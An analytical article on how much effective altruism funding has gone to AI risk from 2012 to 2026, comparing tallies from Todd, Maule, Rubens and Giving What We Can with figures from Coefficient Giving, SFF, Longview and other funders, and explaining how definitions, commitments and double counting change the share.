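# How much effective altruism funding goes to AI risk, 2012 to 2026

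## What counts as effective altruism money, and what counts as spending on AI risk?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that took shape around 2010 and uses evidence and reasoning to direct money and work to where they do the most good. Its donors divide their giving among broad problems called *cause areas*. The main ones are global health and poverty, farm animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks (GCR), which are threats that could kill or disempower a large part of humanity. These risks include advanced AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some money also pays for the movement itself, including its training programmes and fundraising. People in EA call this meta funding.

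Nobody keeps a central account of EA giving, so working out how much of it goes to AI requires adding up the records of about ten funders, who sort and date their grants in different ways.

### The funders

The largest source is a couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff and works through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that began as a project inside GiveWell and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026).

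GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, is the other major organisation in any tally of effective altruism money. It evaluates charities and directs donations to global health programmes, and it funds no AI work.

The other funders are much smaller. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which makes most of its grants to reduce existential risk from AI. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers and donors, gives rough 2025 figures of $35 million for SFF and $60 million for Longview. Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to promise to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies. EA Funds pools donations of all sizes into separate funds for animals, global health, EA infrastructure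 and the long-term future. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid for the FTX Future Fund, which operated for most of 2022 and ended when the exchange went bankrupt that November.

### The AI share as a fraction

The AI share is money given to reduce risks from advanced AI, divided by all EA giving, for a stated set of funders and a stated year. Both halves leave room for choice. Here is an invented year of giving, with one foundation and one charity evaluator:

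| Invented grant | Payer | $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets, on the evaluator's recommendation | Foundation | 20 |
| Other global health | Evaluator's donors | 20 |
| Farm animal welfare | Foundation | 10 |
| AI safety laboratory, covering three years | Foundation | 30 |
| Pandemic preparedness | Foundation | 5 |
| Training for careers in AI safety and biosecurity | Foundation | 5 |
| US criminal justice reform | Foundation | 10 |
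| Total | | 100 |

Enter every grant in full, treat only the laboratory as AI, and the AI share is 30%. Someone who prefers to record money as it goes out would enter $10 million for the laboratory this year, and get 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. A third person might drop criminal justice as not really EA and put pandemics and the training programme together with AI under "catastrophic risk". That gives 40 out of 90, or 44%, which is strictly a GCR share, though a hurried reader may well take it for an AI share. All three have done their sums correctly. (Adding the foundation's list to the evaluator's without noticing that both contain the bed nets would give 30 out of 120, or 25%, and that one is simply a mistake.)

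### Whose money goes in the denominator

The Gates Foundation is the extreme case because it spends billions on the kind of health work that GiveWell admires, and including it would dwarf all other funding. Benjamin Todd's *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) counts only donors who explicitly give under the EA banner, which excludes the Gates Foundation, and acknowledges that this is "a very vague boundary". *Openbook new EA grants database* describes a similar choice for OpenBook, an early public database of about 4,000 grants. It leaves out some donations by the Gates Foundation and by the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin because these "dominated the data but weren't very EA". It is hard to see a better option, but the total for EA funding therefore depends partly on which donors call themselves effective altruists.

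Individual donors raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Such donors, including family foundations, gave $516 million, or 84% of what GiveWell raised in its 2025 year, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). Many of them may have no interest in EA as such; 80,000 Hours noted that GiveWell attracts many funders who will not fund other EA causes. Most tallies include their donations, which lowers the AI share. Private donors to AI work are harder to find. Todd guessed that all longtermist and meta giving outside Open Philanthropy came to $30 million in 2019.

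80,000 Hours counted Open Philanthropy's grants to US policy and scientific research, which came from the same donors but fall outside the usual EA causes. Taking those $54 million out of its $416 million total for 2019 would raise the AI share from just under 10% to 11%. *Historical EA funding data* (Tyler Maule, 2022) left "other" areas, such as criminal justice reform, out of its summary figures, though they had received about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's money. Jacco Rubens's 2025 update put them back. Including such grants makes sense for measuring what EA's biggest donors do with their money, while leaving them out makes sense for comparing the recognised causes with one another. Open Philanthropy gave some support to leaving them out when it set out early plans to spend at least $50 million a year each on policy and science, saying it wanted substantial programmes in both "for a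 variety of practical reasons".

Aidan, a reader commenting on Rubens's post, raised a more basic objection. Aidan argued that being an EA funder is a matter of degree, and that many kinds of grantmakers support charities that people in EA would recognise as their own. Evidence-based work on poverty is older than EA. So perhaps most "EA funding" comes from funders whom nobody counts, in which case the trends in these tallies may be a poor guide to trends in the total. Aidan suggested listing the charities or projects instead, and adding up what they receive from all funders.

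Maule replied that he had raised the idea in both versions of his tally and would still like to do it properly. But getting the data for nearly all the relevant charities was much harder than he had expected, and the few people he had suggested the project to were lukewarm, which he thought was mostly because it looked intractable.

I think Aidan's objection is right about the totals and less clear about the AI share.

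Including uncounted money for poverty work would lower AI risk's share of EA funding, but some AI safety funding is uncounted too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* includes an estimate of $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and few people would call that EA money. Anyone who adds such a funder to the numerator must also add it to the denominator. A bottom-up count has the same boundary problem, because someone still has to decide whether the Against Malaria Foundation, or a university department with one AI safety grant, counts as an EA organization.

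### Which grants go in the numerator

The narrowest definition of AI risk spending covers technical safety research, AI governance, and training people for either. Global catastrophic risk (GCR) funding also includes work on pandemics and nuclear war. Longtermist funding, the label used in many older tallies, is broader still and covers anything meant to improve the long-run future.

Longtermist funding can be much larger than AI funding. In the comments under Maule's post, a reader broke down the $97 million in FTX Future Fund money up to August 2022 that Maule had classed as longtermist. About $20 million was for AI and $30 million for biosecurity, and the rest went to areas such as economic growth and support for "exceptional people".

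Funders' own labels can also be misleading. The same reader found only $1.8 million of AI grants from Open Philanthropy in that year's data. Maule pointed out that Open Philanthropy treated AI as a subset of longtermism, and that its downloadable file listed only one label per grant. One grant of over $13 million from March 2022 had both labels on the website but only "Longtermism" in the file.

Meta funding is the hardest to classify. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund, separate from the AI and biosecurity funds, that has given more than $400 million to research, career support and field-building, including projects that strengthen the EA movement. Only some of that is effectively AI spending. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* adds the whole fund to Coefficient's AI fund and gets a total of about $400 million for 2025, while Coefficient itself reports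 $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building. The higher figure probably comes from the wider category, since the *Bulletin* uses only published grants and so cannot be counting unpublished ones.

Funding categories also change over time. In 2026 EA Funds announced that it was closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. For now, the new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI.

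### Commitments, calendars and double counting

A commitment is a grant that the funder records in full on approval, even if the money is paid out over several years. GiveWell counts its grants this way, but some are conditional, so a charity may receive less than the recorded sum. Coefficient's AI totals are also commitments. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the safety laboratory Redwood Research. Spread evenly, the Epoch grant comes to about $23 million a year, but the full $68 million is counted in the year of approval. A year of large renewals can therefore look like a surge in spending, and the next year like a cut. To smooth out such swings, 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017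 to 2019.

GiveWell has three totals for 2025. It raised $616 million and directed $427 million, a figure that includes donations earmarked for particular charities. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives $418 million in grants committed. The $189 million gap between money raised and money directed is larger than the *Bulletin*'s combined 2025 figures for all AI safety funders except Coefficient (about $154 million). For earlier years the only figure is "money moved", the donations that GiveWell believed it had caused to reach charities, which GiveWell warns is not directly comparable with either newer measure.

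GiveWell's year also runs from February to January, because many donations arrive around New Year. Maule, who used calendar years for everyone else, noticed that Open Philanthropy had reported $26 million of global health grants for January 2022, which fall in 2021 on GiveWell's calendar but in 2022 on Open Philanthropy's.

Double counting is the error most likely to produce a plainly wrong total. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets that will be distributed between 2027 and 2029. Coefficient is paying $212 million and GiveWell $64 million, but GiveWell researched and recommended the whole grant, and it counts everything it recommends as "funds directed". Adding Coefficient's grants to GiveWell's funds directed would therefore count the $212 million twice, while removing the whole grant from GiveWell's figure would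 leave out the $64 million. Rubens suspected that Maule's tally had left out money in this second way for grants with several donors, and removed the duplicates from Open Philanthropy's list instead.

The same money also appears twice in other records. Good Ventures publishes its own database, whose entries also appear in Open Philanthropy's. Many national fundraising groups send their donations through GiveWell. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* explains that its outside partners can pay a recommended charity themselves or have Coefficient do it. Two funders could therefore each reasonably claim the same grant.

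Rubens converted all amounts to 2025 dollars and Maule did not. This does not affect the AI share within a single year, because the adjustment scales AI spending and total spending equally. It does affect a share pooled over many years. Global health dominated the early years, as Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant only in 2015. Unadjusted sums give those early years too little weight, which makes the pooled AI share slightly too high.

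### What the public records leave out

Coefficient Giving keeps a separate grants database for each of its funds. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that Coefficient publishes the "vast majority" of its grants, typically within a few months, and groups some similar grants into one entry. Until mid-2025, most grants also had a page with a short summary. Without those summaries, outsiders have less information for judging whether a recent grant is about AI.

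The delay has already misled people. Rubens estimated GiveWell's 2025 grants by doubling the total for the first half of the year, which made giving appear to fall sharply. A reader pointed to GiveWell's forecast of $350 million, about $155 million more than Rubens's estimate. Another warned that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of that year's spending on global catastrophic risks. Rubens added better figures and withdrew the tentative conclusion that EA funding was in decline.

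An older Open Philanthropy policy page, *Our process for publishing grant pages*, gives the reasons some grants are never published: danger to grantees under hostile governments, requests for privacy, and work on contentious political issues where publicity would help opponents prepare. The last reason applies more to AI policy than to bed nets. AI's share of funding may therefore be higher than published grants suggest, though nobody outside Coefficient can say by how much.

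EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which anyone can download, lists 1,591 grants between 2017 and 2025. It omits grants that the fund managers and grantees agree to keep private, though the Transformative AI Fund plans to include these in the totals of its quarterly reports. Updates have also been late. A reader of *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* (2023) complained that the 2022 total took a year to reach its correct value, with no warning on the website in the meantime.

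The most convenient place to start is now the site that Brian Foerster announced in *EA Grants Database* in February 2026. A script collects figures from the major EA funders that publish individual grants or totals, and Foerster can rerun it in seconds. Early visitors found that Coefficient's grants stopped in September and that the smallest entries looked like parsing errors, and Foerster fixed both within days. The site still leaves out any grants that funders don't publish.

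## How large was the AI share up to 2022?

AI risk received about 10% of effective altruism money in 2019, according to Benjamin Todd's estimate for 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. Tyler Maule's tally covers 2012 to August 2022, but its main chart combines AI with other longtermist work. Both rely mostly on Open Philanthropy's grants, and a handful of those grants make up most of the AI money.

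### Todd's estimate for 2019

Todd calculated his figures in early 2020, called them "extremely rough", and did not check them with the funders. The last column below excludes the US policy and science grants.

| Cause | $ millions in 2019 | Share of total | Share without policy and science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 185 | 44% | 51% |
| Farm animal welfare | 55 | 13% | 15% |
| Biosecurity | 41 | 10% | 11% |
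| AI risk | 40 | 10% | 11% |
| US policy | 32 | 8% | – |
| Meta | 26 | 6% | 7% |
| Scientific research | 22 | 5% | – |
| Other catastrophic risks | 11 | 3% | 3% |
| Everything else | 4 | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 416 | 100% | 100% |

Todd concluded that "it doesn't seem fair to say that EA is dominated by AI". Global health received more than four times as much as AI. AI, biosecurity and the other catastrophic risks together received $92 million, half as much as global health.

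He averaged the 2017 to 2019 grants in Open Philanthropy's database, made minor adjustments, and got about $260 million a year. He then added $80 million from other donors, using GiveWell's records. So about $340 million of the total comes from published records.

The rest of Todd's estimate is guesswork of varying quality. GiveWell thought it influenced about $20 million a year more than it could track, so Todd added that. He then tallied the medium-sized longtermist and meta donors he knew about, rounded up to $30 million, and divided this among causes based on his impressions. For animal welfare, he looked at EA Funds, where donors had given about $9 million to the animal fund and $11.6 million to the long-term and meta funds. Applying that ratio to his $30 million gave $23 million for animals. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, put its own influence at about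 $11 million, so $23 million for the whole field was plausible. He also included another $5 million for global health and $1 million for climate and mental health. All the pieces add up to $419 million, close to his total.

The $30 million guess matters most here because any AI donors Todd missed would belong in it. If the right number was $60 million and all the extra money went to AI, the animal estimate would also rise, since Todd derived it from the same guess. AI would then have $70 million out of $469 million, or 15%. That is one and a half times the share Todd estimated, but still far below global health's.

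AI had a larger share of people than of money. Among the most engaged respondents to the 2019 EA Survey, AI accounted for 18% of the causes people said they were working on, and global poverty for 6%. To combine people and money, Todd valued a year's work at $100,000, which put AI at 13% of all resources. He warned that this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but an error that large would only move AI's share to 10% (at $10,000 a year) or 17% (at $1 million).

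### Two grants behind the AI figure

Most of Todd's $40 million probably came from two grants. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). Averaged over Todd's three years, the grants come to $28 million a year, about 70% of his AI figure, unless his adjustments removed some of that money.

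Other AI grants were much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a three-year grant of $3.75 million in October 2017 to the institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford got about $2 million in March 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017).

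The AI share of any single year therefore depends on whether one of the two big grants falls in it. To see by how much, hold everything else at Todd's average and enter each big grant in full in the year of its award:

| Year | Large grant | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI, $30 million | 10% |
| 2018 | None | 3% |
| 2019 | CSET, $55 million | 15% |

The real shares will have been different, because the other grants also varied. But the AI share in this example falls by two thirds and then grows fivefold without any change in the funder's priorities. If the money is counted in the year it was due to be paid, OpenAI gets $10 million and CSET $11 million in 2019, and the AI share that year is 8%. Todd's averaging was a sensible response to this problem, though a three-year average still gives a lot of weight to a grant meant to last five years.

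Open Philanthropy later gave CSET, a think tank, another $8 million and committed $38.9 million over three years in a separate grant. Together with the original grant, that makes about $102 million.

It is debatable how much of this money was for reducing AI risk. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was advancing the state of the art in AI research. It expected the main benefit to come from a partnership, in which Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. It gave several reasons for the grant's unusual size, including that OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups working only on risk if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Another reason was that OpenAI had enough other income that $30 million would not make it too dependent on one funder, which was less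 true of the safety groups.

CSET worked on national and international security and emerging technology, with an initial focus on AI and security, according to Open Philanthropy. A count of what funders spent on AI risk should probably include both grants, because Open Philanthropy made them as part of its programme on the problem. A narrower count, limited to safety research and work aimed squarely at catastrophic risk, could exclude both, which would leave AI with about 3% of EA money on Todd's figures.

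### Maule's tally, 2012 to 2022

Maule compiled *Historical EA funding data* partly for an article in *Time* magazine, after a journalist could not quickly find a source for total EA funding. In the August 2022 version, he found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. He later produced a second version with estimates for 2023, which has its own totals.

The remaining 37% in the summary, about $960 million, covers animal welfare, EA infrastructure, and a category called "Longtermism and Catastrophic Risk Prevention", which includes AI. AI must therefore have received much less than 37%. When a reader asked for separate figures for AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk, Maule gave estimates for Open Philanthropy alone, which exclude FTX and the smaller funders.

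In Todd's 2019 figures, excluding policy and science, AI received 23% of the money that did not go to global health. Applying that share to Maule's remaining 37% suggests that AI received about 8% of all EA giving over the decade. This is only a guess, because it assumes that one year's pattern held for ten years, and Open Philanthropy made no longtermist grants before 2015.

Global health makes up a larger share of Maule's total than of Todd's, partly because global health giving grew at the end of the period. Maule counts about $400 million for global health in 2021, more than twice Todd's figure for 2019. If giving to causes other than global health and AI had stayed level, AI giving would have had to grow by more than half between 2019 and 2021 to keep its share.

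A reader also asked why Maule's number for 2019 was so different from Todd's. Maule replied that Todd seemed to include every entry in Open Philanthropy's database, while Maule filtered out subjects such as criminal justice reform. Maule's other reason was that Todd added guesses for undocumented donors. The guesses come to $79 million and the policy and science grants to $54 million. Without them, Todd's total would fall to roughly $286 million.

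A third difference, which Maule did not mention, is that he entered Open Philanthropy's grants by calendar year. The whole $55 million for CSET therefore falls in 2019, while Todd's average includes only a third of it. Maule's total for 2019 should therefore be smaller than Todd's, but its longtermist share is probably higher.

Large multi-year grants to other causes also distort the annual shares. Maule expected animal charities to receive about 5% of EA funding in 2022, their smallest share since 2015. A reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had made several large animal welfare grants in 2021 that would pay out over two or three years. Animal charities may therefore have had more money to spend in 2022 than they were granted that year.

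### The missing AI grants of 2022

Maule counted $139.5 million in longtermist grants for 2022 up to August, with $97 million from FTX and $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. One reader of the tally sorted Open Philanthropy's grants by cause and found only $1.8 million for AI, compared with $14.4 million for biosecurity and $26.2 million for "Longtermism". The $1.8 million was a single grant for a fellowship supporting 11 machine learning researchers over five years. FTX had given about $20 million to AI, so the reader concluded that it had outspent Open Philanthropy on AI by ten to one.

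Maule replied that this was not true, because the downloadable file listed AI grants under "Longtermism", including the March 2022 grant of over $13 million.

Good Ventures' grants list still shows the double labels. Its June 2022 entries include $1.6 million for the Century Fellowship, labeled both "Longtermism" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and just under $2 million for Epoch, labeled "Global Catastrophic Risks" and the same AI label. Adding these two grants and the March grant to the $1.8 million gives at least $18 million, ten times what the reader found and close to FTX's figure. The true amount could well be higher, since this adds only three grants.

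The error affects the AI share as well as the comparison between funders. With the reader's numbers, AI was 16% of the longtermist money in the tally. Moving just the March grant to its correct place raises that share to 25%.

Open Philanthropy also later renamed and rearranged its categories. Open Philanthropy (2022) listed its support for Should We Studio, which makes videos about EA ideas, under "effective altruism community growth". A later version of its database lists a $2.3 million grant to the studio under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Anyone who rebuilds Maule's tally from the newer labels will probably find more money for catastrophic risk and less for meta work than he did.

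### FTX in 2022

The FTX Future Fund was trying to give away $100 million in 2022, according to *ftx future fund and longtermism*, a forum post from before FTX collapsed. Longtermism received roughly 30% of EA giving by the post's estimate, and the new fund was expected to increase that share drastically. By August the fund had passed its target, with about $132 million in longtermist and infrastructure grants.

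FTX gave $20 million for AI through 76 grants. One of the largest was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on language models. A smaller grant paid one person $50,000 for six months of safety research. FTX also gave about $35 million for EA infrastructure, more than all other funders combined had given in the previous two years.

AI therefore received about 15% of FTX's longtermist and infrastructure money. FTX greatly increased total longtermist funding, but its effect on AI funding was smaller than a chart of that total suggests.

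Maule also projected the figures to the end of the year. Open Philanthropy had announced its grants only up to about June, so he divided its total by 0.49, the proportion of grants made between January and June in earlier years. He expected FTX's infrastructure grants to reach $41.6 million. With these adjustments, longtermist funding for 2022 came to around $200 million.

FTX's bankruptcy in November removed the basis for the projection. Excluding FTX from the figures up to August cuts longtermist funding by 70%, from $139.5 million to $42.5 million. Identifiable AI grants fall by less, from about $35 million to $15 million, so AI's share of longtermist funding rises from 25% to 35%. FTX was not the only reason to expect a record year, because Open Philanthropy had planned to recommend roughly twice as much across all its causes in 2022 as in 2021.

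Some FTX grants that had already been paid also came into doubt. GiveWell received $1.5 million from the FTX Foundation in February 2022 and had passed all of it on to charities by June. After the bankruptcy, GiveWell said it would cooperate in returning the donation. If it did return the money, a tally that still lists FTX as the donor is wrong, even though the charities were paid.

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy opened a programme for affected Future Fund grantees. Where it replaced a lost grant, the same project can appear twice in the records, first under FTX and then under Open Philanthropy. Some of the growth in Open Philanthropy's grants after November 2022 may therefore be replacement funding for projects already counted.

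## How large has the AI share become since 2023?

AI risk received about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's money in 2024 and about a third in 2025. Coefficient expects to give nearly three times as much to AI in 2026, but its global health giving is growing so fast that AI's share of its budget may hardly change. Across all EA funders, AI's share was probably between 18% and 24% in 2025, up from about 10% in 2019, and it could reach a third in 2026.

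### Coefficient Giving in 2024 and 2025

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Giving What We Can, a charity-pledge organization, estimated Coefficient Giving's total for 2024 at about $650 million in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025). Moore added in a comment that the total was between $600 million and $700 million, "depending how you measure it". AI's share in 2024 was therefore about 26%, with a range of 24% to 28%.

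Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a total of "over $1 billion" for 2025, up by more than 50%. AI work, as Coefficient defines it, can therefore have received at most 35% of that total.

Nearly all of the rise in the AI share came from technical research, which grew from $46 million to $157 million, or from 7% of Coefficient's giving to almost 16%. The rest of the AI money grew from $122 million to $194 million, only slightly faster than Coefficient's total giving, so its share stayed at about 19%.

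Coefficient's definition does not mention AI policy, so it is unclear whether these totals include policy grants. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described a separate governance and policy team, whose work ranged from national policy and international coordination to tracking trends in AI. He named Epoch AI as one of the team's grantees. Coefficient presented Epoch's recent $68 million renewal alongside its AI totals, which suggests the totals cover at least part of that team's work. They may still leave out grants to influence legislation.

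The wider count of about $400 million, which includes all of Coefficient's general catastrophic-risk fund, would raise the ceiling for 2025 to 40%.

### 2023 and the 12% figure

Coefficient's own series starts in 2024, so the 2023 figure comes from Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants, which total about $46 million. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) puts the funder's annual giving at more than $750 million, which would make the AI share 6%. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) puts annual giving steady at about $650 million from 2022 until 2025, which would make the share 7%.

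Coefficient's $168 million for 2024 includes field-building, while the $46 million omits unpublished grants and probably also most of what Open Philanthropy spent on training and career support for people entering the field. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that the share quadrupled in 2024.

It is hard to say how much real growth there was between the two years. Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new catastrophic-risk commitments early in 2023, but it spent much of that year hiring, and Berger wrote that its grantmaking in the area "hasn't increased much yet". It planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. AI and biosecurity grants together then more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, from $198 million to $416 million.

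People still cite an older figure of 12% for AI's share of Open Philanthropy's giving. It comes from dividing about $336 million in AI safety grants by $2.8 billion in total grants since the organisation's founding. That was a reasonable average for a period when global health dominated, but it is a poor guide to the present because Coefficient committed more to AI in 2025 alone than in that whole period.

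### Coefficient Giving in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion for the year. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. In March, Coefficient Giving had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time starting new organisations that could absorb more money later.

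Funding for other causes is also growing. Biosecurity has received over $150 million so far in 2026, compared with $65 million in 2025. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

These three amounts total at least $2.15 billion, already more than the $2 billion that *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported in September as Coefficient's likely total for the year. In the same interview, Alexander Berger said that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as in 2025, so the $2 billion is best read as a minimum. The $2.15 billion also excludes spending on farm animals, scientific research, housing policy and Coefficient's other work.

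That other work received about $480 million in 2025, assuming that $100 million went to GiveWell's recommendations, the annual level Open Philanthropy had settled on in 2023. If it gets $480 million again, and the three announced amounts turn out exactly as stated, Coefficient will give $2.63 billion in 2026. AI funding would have nearly tripled, and its share would have risen three points to 38%.

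The AI share could fall. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes plans to expand across the health and wellbeing portfolio, beyond the GiveWell money. If the $480 million doubled, the total would be $3.1 billion and AI's share would be 32%.

AI's share could be much higher if GiveWell cannot grant Coefficient's full $1 billion this year. GiveWell called the money a "near-term" commitment. By the middle of 2026 it had committed just over $400 million in grants, and it expected the year's total, from all its donors, to approach or exceed $1 billion. Other donors supplied most of GiveWell's money in 2025, so perhaps only half of Coefficient's billion will become grants in 2026. With $500 million for GiveWell's recommendations and $480 million for the other work, AI's share would be 47%. But Coefficient's total would then be only $2.13 billion,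 which is hard to reconcile with Berger's remark that spending had already more than doubled with about four months of the year left.

The plausible range for AI's share is 32% to 47%, and the lower half looks more likely. All three calculations use exactly $1 billion for AI funding, and each further $100 million would add about two percentage points to the share.

AI's share will be harder to maintain in 2027. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 30 November 2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. If half of the malaria money comes in 2027, GiveWell's recommendations will receive $2.5 billion that year. If funding for biosecurity and the other work didn't change, AI would need about $1.9 billion to stay at 38%. If AI funding stayed at $1 billion, its share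 would drop to 24%.

### All EA funders

In his 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco Rubens tried to extend the older tallies to the whole movement. He combined the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and added summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators. At first he thought AI and other longtermist work was crowding out global health funding, and that the effect had become clear in 2025.

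One reader replied that, in Rubens's data, longtermist funding fell more than global health funding between 2022 and 2024, by 13% compared with 9%. The apparent squeeze on global health therefore depended on 2025, the year with the least complete records. After Rubens corrected his recent figures and added Longview and Founders Pledge, total funding no longer appeared to decline. GiveWell's grants held steady but did not grow as fast as the total.

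Rubens pointed out that his corrected figures for 2024 and 2025 are not really comparable with those for earlier years, because only the later figures allow for unpublished Open Philanthropy grants. Late publication only partly explained the missing grants. Berger had warned in March 2025 that the grants database generally left out grants made with other donors' money, and those donors accounted for about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024.

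Rubens also made a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants and found that AI funding had grown, while the other areas received about as much as over the previous five years. He now directs readers to Foerster's database.

Giving What We Can surveys organisations instead of adding up grants. Moore and Hoeijmakers estimated that about 20% of the movement's $1.2 billion went to global catastrophic risks in 2024. Moore put the 2025 share at about 30% of $2 billion, based on what he called "a rough look" with help from the AI model Claude. These estimates imply a rise from about $240 million to about $600 million.

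Most of the rise in the share probably comes from relabelling. The 2024 breakdown had a separate 10% for meta charities, and the 2025 breakdown has no such category. Global health was 50% in both years, and changes of only a few points in the shares for animals, climate and unclassified giving cancelled out. The missing 10% therefore seems to have been counted under catastrophic risks.

Coefficient's own figures support this. Moore and Hoeijmakers put Open Philanthropy's 2024 giving to catastrophic risks at 20% of its total, or $130 million, and its giving to meta charities at another 20%. But Coefficient reports $168 million for AI alone that year, so some of the AI money must have been in the meta category. Most of that category may well have been field-building for catastrophic risks, since Coefficient's programme for effective-giving and career groups had only about $10 million a year.

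Using Coefficient's figures for AI and biosecurity in both years avoids the relabelling. By Giving What We Can's percentages, all other funders gave roughly $100 million to catastrophic risks in each of 2024 and 2025. Adding these to Coefficient's figures gives a share of 25% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Funding for these risks and funding for everything else both grew by about 70%. One big reason other funding grew is that money moved by GiveWell, excluding Coefficient's contribution, doubled to about $490 million, according to Moore.

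That $490 million seems to be money GiveWell received, not money it granted, since GiveWell committed only $418 million in grants in 2025. Counting grants instead would raise the share going to AI and other catastrophic risks by one or two percentage points.

### The other AI funders

Coefficient's AI grants alone were 14% of all EA giving in 2024 and 18% in 2025, based on Giving What We Can's totals. The full AI share is higher because other funders also gave to AI, but Giving What We Can does not separate AI from other catastrophic risks.

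SFF allocated $34 million to 89 organisations in 2025. About $29 million of it, or 86%, was for AI, and most of the rest was for biosecurity. The AI figure could be from $28 million to $31 million, depending on how one counts organisations that work on several causes.

Longview directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Moore's figure for Longview is only about $30 million across all causes. The difference may be because Giving What We Can counts money that donors pay into an organisation's own accounts, while Longview moves most of its money by recommending grants to donors.

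Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare, planned to give about $30 million in 2025. David Althaus, one of its founders, commented under the post by Moore and Hoeijmakers that the figure might be closer to $40 million. Macroscopic did not share its final figures with Giving What We Can, so Moore's 2025 total excludes it. The same is true of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which gives roughly $10 million a year.

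These funders and a few smaller grantmakers gave about $140 million to AI in 2025. AI's share of EA giving comes to 24% when we add that to Coefficient's $351 million and add the missing money to Moore's total. The true share is probably a little lower, because some of these funders pass on money from one another, so it is counted twice.

| Year | Funders | Kind of work | $ millions | Total, $ millions | Share | Source |
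|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Published AI safety grants | 46 | 650 to 750+ | 6–7% | Grants database; Berger; Moore |
| 2024 | Coefficient | AI safety, security, field-building | 168 | about 650 | 26% | Coefficient Giving; Moore and Hoeijmakers |
| 2025 | Coefficient | AI safety, security, field-building | 351 | over 1,000 | at most 35% | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026, forecast | Coefficient | AI safety, security, field-building | over 1,000 | 2,130 to 3,110 | 32–47% | Coefficient Giving, with the assumptions above |
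| 2024 | All EA | Catastrophic risks, without meta | 240 | 1,200 | 20% | Moore and Hoeijmakers |
| 2025 | All EA | Catastrophic risks, no separate meta category | 600 | 2,000 | 30% | Moore |
| 2025 | All EA | AI only | 351 to 490 | 2,000 to 2,070 | 18–24% | Funders' own figures; Moore |

Some of the smaller funders are expanding quickly in 2026. A running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and Macroscopic plans to give $100 million this year. EA Funds is starting its Transformative AI Fund with only about $1 million.

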